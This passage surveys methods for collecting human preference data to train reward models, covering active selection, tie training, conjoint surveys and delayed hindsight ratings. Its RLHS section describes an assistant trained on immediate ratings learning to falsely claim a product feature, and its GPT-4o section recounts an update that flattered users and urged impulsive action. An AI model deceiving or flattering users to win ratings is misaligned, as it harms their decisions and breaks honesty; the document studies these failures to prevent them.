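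Both approaches can miss a difference that the model doesn't represent. Consider a reward model without any feature for religion, which scores the religious and secular answers to the grieving user as if they were the same text. The feature difference is zero, and so are the expected information, the predicted gap and Guo and colleagues' measure of spread. People may care deeply about the choice, but none of these three rules would select the comparison.

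Selection also makes the answers unrepresentative. Suppose an AI judge compares versions A and B of an assistant and is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons. People would pick A in 70% of those 8,000 and in half of the other 2,000. A's true win rate is 66%, but a developer who asks only about the uncertain comparisons will get 50%, no matter how many people answer.

This problem affects a reward model less if it can distinguish the two kinds of comparison, as with the medical and everyday prompts. Otherwise, it will best fit the kind that the rule favored.

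Standard formulas for margins of error often assume that earlier answers didn't influence the choice of questions, so they may be unreliable here even when the model is right. Zhao and Jun's theoretical algorithm avoids this problem by asking all its chosen questions again at the end and fitting the final model only to the new answers. Their simpler greedy rule skips this step.

### Random selection with unequal chances

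A developer can favor informative questions without excluding the others. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) select comparisons at random, giving higher probabilities to those the model is likely to get wrong. They then apply the correction from prediction-powered inference, which remains unbiased with unequal probabilities as long as the developer knows every probability and none is zero.

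By contrast, a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs gives all the others no chance, so no weighting can repair the result.

The best chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, meaning the square root of its expected squared error. Suppose people disagree with the AI judge on 4% of the 8,000 confident comparisons and 36% of the 2,000 uncertain ones. The typical errors are 0.2 and 0.6, so each uncertain comparison should have three times the chance of a confident one. With an average of 400 human labels, the standard errors of the estimated win rate are:

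| How the developer sets the chances | Confident comparisons | Uncertain comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.6 points |
| Best | 2.9% | 8.6% | 1.4 points |
| Backwards | 4.6% | 1.5% | 2.3 points |
| Half best, half equal | 3.4% | 6.3% | 1.4 points |
| Half backwards, half equal | 4.3% | 2.8% | 1.8 points |

All five estimates are unbiased, even the one based on a completely mistaken idea of where the AI judge goes wrong. The mistake makes that estimate less precise, because a rare error with a tiny chance of selection gets an enormous weight when it is selected, as Jumbo did in the circus example. Mixing in equal chances of selection barely reduces precision when the uncertainty scores are good and limits the damage when they are bad. Zrnic and Candès recommend such a mixture, with a half-and-half split as the default when they update the model during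 collection.

One test of the method used a Pew survey about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging after the 2020 election. A model predicted each person's answer from background information such as age and party. For Biden's messaging, active selection needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample, but only about 25% fewer than selecting people with equal chances and using the same predictions. Most of the reduction therefore came from the predictions. Choosing whom to ask mattered more in an analysis of age and income in census data, where it saved over 60% compared with equal chances.

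Active selection did worse than selection with equal chances when Zrnic and Candès trained the model on only ten answers and never updated it. When they retrained it after every 100 new answers, active selection needed about 30% fewer answers than selection with equal chances for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump.

Language models present a similar risk because they are often overconfident. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. Relying on that confidence alone often gave wide margins of error. Their method estimates the size of the model's errors, allows for error in that estimate, and moves towards giving every text an equal chance of selection when the confidence scores look unreliable. Its estimates were essentially never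 worse than those from equal-chance selection or ordinary active selection.

These tests estimated averages and simple regressions, and none trained an assistant. A developer could still apply the principle to a reward model by recording each comparison's chance of selection and weighting the Bradley-Terry loss accordingly.

The random share of the questions also helps the developer find errors that the model can't flag. If half of 1,000 labels go to comparisons chosen uniformly at random, a type of prompt that makes up 5% of the total will receive about 25 labels from that half. If the model predicts that A wins 95% of those comparisons but people are evenly split, A will win about 12 or 13 of them instead of the expected 24. The developer will notice the difference only by checking that type of prompt separately.

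## Changing the comparison, the question and the timing

Active elicitation chooses among comparisons that are already available. A developer can also experiment on how people judge, by changing one thing and comparing the answers with those of a control group. The developer may change the two responses, the wording of the question, or when people answer it.

### How a model learns to reward length

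Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out how DPO comes to reward a spurious feature. With one feature that matters, quality, and one that doesn't, length, their result reduces to

weight on length ≈ (2/β) × (v_q × m_l − c × m_q) / (v_q × v_l − c²)

Here m_q and m_l are the winner's average advantage over the loser in quality and in length, v_q and v_l are the average squared differences in quality and length, and c is the average product of the two differences. The approximation holds when the predicted win rates stay close to 50%.

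The first term in the numerator is the mean bias, which arises when winners are longer than losers on average. The second is leakage, which arises when differences in quality and length are correlated, so that some of the credit for one goes to the other. The table sets β, v_q and v_l to 1 and m_q to 0.2.

| Situation | m_l | c | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
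| Mean bias only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leakage only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

Leakage on its own makes the model penalize length. If better responses tend to be longer but winning responses aren't longer than losing ones, the best explanation is that length counts against a response.

In the last row the two effects cancel, as they do whenever judges choose by quality alone and follow the Bradley-Terry model. Better responses are longer, so winners are slightly longer too, but with enough data the model attributes the wins to quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise treated correlated features as a problem that unlimited data would solve. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is generally nonzero, which is true for arbitrary values of these averages. In a real dataset, however, length gains weight only if it helps predict the winner beyond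 what the model already gets from quality. That can happen because judges like length, because the model measures quality poorly, or because choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve, all of which are likely in practice.

More comparisons from the same source don't help in these cases. Every quantity in the formula is an average over that source, so a larger sample only makes the estimate of the same wrong weight more precise. The weight does harm when the pattern changes after release, for example when users start asking questions that deserve short answers. In one test, a small neural network learned from pairs in which spurious features usually favored the better option, then faced pairs in which they favored the worse one. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, the network's accuracy was around 25% with both 2,000 and 128,000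 training pairs.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a spurious feature. A short and a padded version of the same answer would be a tie if the padding did no harm. The developer picks the winner of each tie by flipping a coin and adds the pair to the training data like any other comparison.

DPO makes larger updates when a label contradicts the model's prediction. If the model favors the longer version, a coin flip that picks the shorter one therefore changes the model more than a flip that picks the longer one. On average, coin-flip labels reduce the model's preference for length until it scores the two versions equally. The weight on quality hardly changes, because the two versions don't differ in quality.

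In the formula, ties count toward the average squared difference in length and shrink everything else in proportion to their share of the data. If a quarter of the data are ties with typical differences in length, the weight in the second row of the table falls from 0.20 to 0.15. If the average squared difference among the ties is five times as large, the weight falls to 0.075. Ties between responses that differ greatly in length therefore help more than ties between responses of similar length.

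The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In training, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size almost always favored the better hotel too. The table shows how often the model picked the better hotel when that pattern held, when it was absent and when it was reversed.

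| Training data | Pattern kept | Pattern removed | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

There were equal numbers of both kinds of tie, so the extra data alone can't explain the advantage of the high-contrast ones. The two hotels in each tie were nearly, but not exactly, equal in value.

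A model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores both responses equally. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) therefore proposed using only the ties with the largest score gaps. Selecting large gaps is risky with ordinary comparisons because a confident prediction is often right, but any gap on a tie is an error. On a hotel task, accuracy under a reversed pattern was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones, and 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. On a second task, where the spurious feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

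### Who decides that two responses are equal

No person judged the ties in these tests of selection. On the hotel task, a program replaced the irrelevant details in the winning hotel's profile. On the emoji task, it deleted every emoji from the preferred response. The researchers had decided beforehand that these features shouldn't matter, and a coin flip decided each label. In this form, tie training is more like a length penalty than a new round of human feedback, because it changes the training data without adding any information about people.

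Ties do have an advantage over examples in which the response with the unwanted feature always loses, like the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues made by rewriting answers. Those examples keep lowering the reward for the feature after the bias is gone, so the reward model can end up penalizing lists or long answers. Ties only push the feature's effect on the reward toward zero. They can also reduce the model's reliance on features nobody has thought of, as long as the tied responses happen to differ in them.

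Tie training counts as a change in data collection when people identify the ties. The post suggests letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good. Its authors believe some companies already do this but leave those pairs out of training. The post also suggests having a language model change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then asking people to check that the quality is the same.

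Simply adding such pairs to DPO may reduce performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that explicitly labeled ties did so on translation and summarization under ordinary DPO. Their own versions of DPO, which give a tie its own probability, avoided the loss. These versions refine the estimator, and they need judges who can report a tie.

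Judges can also be wrong about which responses are equal. Suppose they credit a response with one point for each step of quality and half a point for each step of length, although length is worth nothing. They will call two responses equal when one is a step longer and half a step worse. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to score them equally, which preserves the half point for length. The post acknowledges that tie training can't go beyond the best judgment available. Tie training can still help if slow, careful judges identify the ties and hurried ones supplied the original data, since the ties will then reduce any bias that only the hurried judges have.

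### Varying features at random

People can also judge matched pairs, as they did for Bharadwaj and colleagues, and their answers then show how much a feature affects choices.

A conjoint survey, common in marketing and political science, extends the idea to many features at once. Respondents choose between two products or candidates whose attributes the researcher has set at random. A developer could write each answer in eight versions that vary in length (long or short), format (lists or prose) and tone (warm or neutral), then show judges two versions drawn at random. Suppose judges choose long versions 55% of the time and short versions 45%. Because length varied at random, no other feature of the versions can explain the ten-point difference. Half of the pairs contain two versions of the same length, which pulls both figures toward 50%, so the long version wins 60% of the pairs that differ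 in length.

For the listed features, a conjoint survey removes both problems that Moya and colleagues describe. Length and tone are uncorrelated by design, and if winners are longer on average, that is because length affected the choice. The main difference from tie training is that the developer measures how much the judges respond to length instead of assuming that it is worthless.

The method is harder to apply to chatbot answers than to products. A researcher can change a hotel's price without changing anything else, but a longer answer usually says something more, or says the same thing less clearly. The ten points are also an average. Length may help an explanation of a tax rule and hurt the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a developer who wants to correct a reward model needs the effect for each kind of prompt. Like any experiment on choices, the survey can't show whether people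 prefer a longer answer because they want the detail or because they wrongly assume more effort went into it.

### Getting people to choose as the model assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way a model assumes, instead of fitting a model to the way people choose. Participants learned a delivery game, including how many points everything was worth, and then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to move them towards either the partial-return model, in which people add up the points within a route, or the regret model, in which people judge how far a route falls short of the best possible play.

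In this game, the two models differ on a route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal. Such a route can score more points than one straight towards the goal, but it has more regret.

The researchers tried three changes, each with a randomly assigned control group. In the first, the screen displayed each route's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two and practiced choosing by it. In the third, only the question changed. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which suggests partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which suggests regret.

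Two follow-ups made the task harder. In one, participants trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game with different rewards. In the other, the delivery game had tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. In this version, the researchers also tried to move people towards a third model, change in expected return, which counts luck as well as the decision. For this model, they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

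| Change | Target model | People (changed/control) | Shift towards the target | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
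| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | None | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significant | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significant | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | Not significant | Mixed |

For the last column, the researchers learned rewards from each group's choices and compared how often those rewards led to near-optimal play. They judged the difference by looking at the curves, not with a statistical test. Their tests of the shift compared individual choices, so a few unusual people in groups of nine or ten could have strongly influenced the results.

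Displaying the quantities had strong effects, but a developer can't do this in practice, because calculating them requires the rewards the developer is trying to learn. Training is practical, but training in regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since participants trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the model than those trained in partial return. Training in regret also had less room to help, because the untrained control group already chose largely according to regret. The control group's choices fit the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fit the partial return model.

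Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small and hard to predict. When the game included tunnels, the question meant to encourage change in expected return moved people significantly towards regret instead.

### Better measurement or better obedience

Such changes might alter people's values to suit the algorithm rather than measure them more accurately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values. They could partly check this because participants had learned the true rewards in advance. If the changes had distorted what participants expressed, the rewards learned from their preferences should have produced worse play, but they mostly produced better play.

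The exception is the group trained in partial return and tested on the same game. Their choices fit the model much better than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from them were worse. The researchers attribute this to the partial-return model's difficulty in identifying rewards. Anyone who looked only at how well the model predicted choices would have counted the training as a success. A chatbot developer would be in that position because they have no true rewards to check against.

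Asking a more specific question is one of the easier changes to defend. A person may honestly think that one route had the better outcome and the other showed the better decision. When asked "Which do you prefer?", people have to choose which of these to judge, and the developer doesn't know which they chose. A more specific question removes this ambiguity, provided the developer records what it asked. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of answer, which are more informative together than either is alone. In a lottery, for example, judgments of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while judgments of decisions show that buying a ticket was a mistake.

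Training people to apply a formula is harder to defend. If judges care about something the formula omits, and training stops them from acting on it, the data will no longer reflect that concern and no estimator can recover it. For chatbots, the choice between these two formulas matters mainly in long conversations and multi-step tasks.

### Asking after the outcome is known

A judge who answers at the end of a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping assistant. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see whether any of three models has it. If none does and the customer rates the conversation immediately, the assistant gets a better rating for falsely claiming that one does than for telling the truth.

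Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating. A language model simulates the customer's decision and its result, such as the discovery that the television lacks 8K, and the judge gives feedback only after seeing both. The method can tolerate errors in the simulation, as long as they don't depend on what the assistant says. Suppose an honest answer gets a rating of 3, a customer who bought the wrong television gives a 1, and a satisfied customer gives a 5. If the simulation wrongly reports success 20% of the time, a false claim gets an average rating of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is still lower than the honest answer's 3.

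A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, also served as the judge during training. Satisfaction rose as training continued with both immediate and hindsight feedback, but the customers' real benefit rose only with hindsight feedback and fell below zero with immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues measured the benefit as −1 for a purchase that missed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

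The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to use either an assistant trained with immediate feedback or one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and had the option to return it. Afterward, all participants rated the service again.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
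|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who compared the two assistants in the usual way would have found almost no difference. More participants would not have helped, because the first rating measured the wrong thing. This is strong evidence for changing when people answer, at least where an assistant has information that its user can't check. It doesn't show how well the method works when people supply the training feedback, because in this study they only evaluated the results.

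Lang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by modeling what the judge believed about hidden errors. A developer who shows the judge what happened doesn't need to know those beliefs, but must be able to simulate or observe the outcome. A missing feature on a television is easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences that unfold over many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Outcomes also involve luck, so a judge who sees that a sensible investment lost money may rate good advice poorly. Showing several simulated outcomes instead of one would reduce that problem.

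### The GPT-4o update

A change in how OpenAI used feedback led to a public failure in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also changed how memory was used and how fresh the data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

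The clicks had the advantage of coming from real users judging answers to their own questions, but they were immediate reactions, and users decided when to click. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues' results also suggest looking beyond short-term feedback.

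The tests before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on the same buttons, on side-by-side choices and on how much people use the product, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

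The episode shows that a new source of feedback can bring a new bias, and that a trial based on similar feedback can miss it. It is weaker evidence about the clicks themselves. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how the model would have behaved with the new reward alone. The company also doesn't reject the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

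### Judges who know they are training an AI

Users who click a button may be thinking only of the answer in front of them, whereas contractors know that their choices will shape a product. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested whether this knowledge changes how people behave. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs money. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

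Those participants were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money, in five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. The payouts were small, from $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an account by the researchers' university, WashU. The change in behavior persisted even after they learned that they were no longer training the AI. Treiman found the apparent wish to teach fairness encouraging, but warned that "other people might have different agendas".

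Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the developer wants to know. The trainers' answers are misleading for predicting which offers people accept in ordinary life, but they may be better than ordinary answers for learning how people think an AI should behave, because the participants were thinking about that question. Similarly, a chatbot user may enjoy flattery and still not want an assistant that flatters everyone, so a thumbs-up and a considered judgment about the assistant's behavior can differ without either being a mistake.

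A developer can measure the difference by reminding a random half of its judges, before each session, that their choices will shape how the assistant treats other people. If the two halves choose alike, the developer can pool their answers. Otherwise, it has to decide which question it meant to ask, and it can't settle that by collecting more data.
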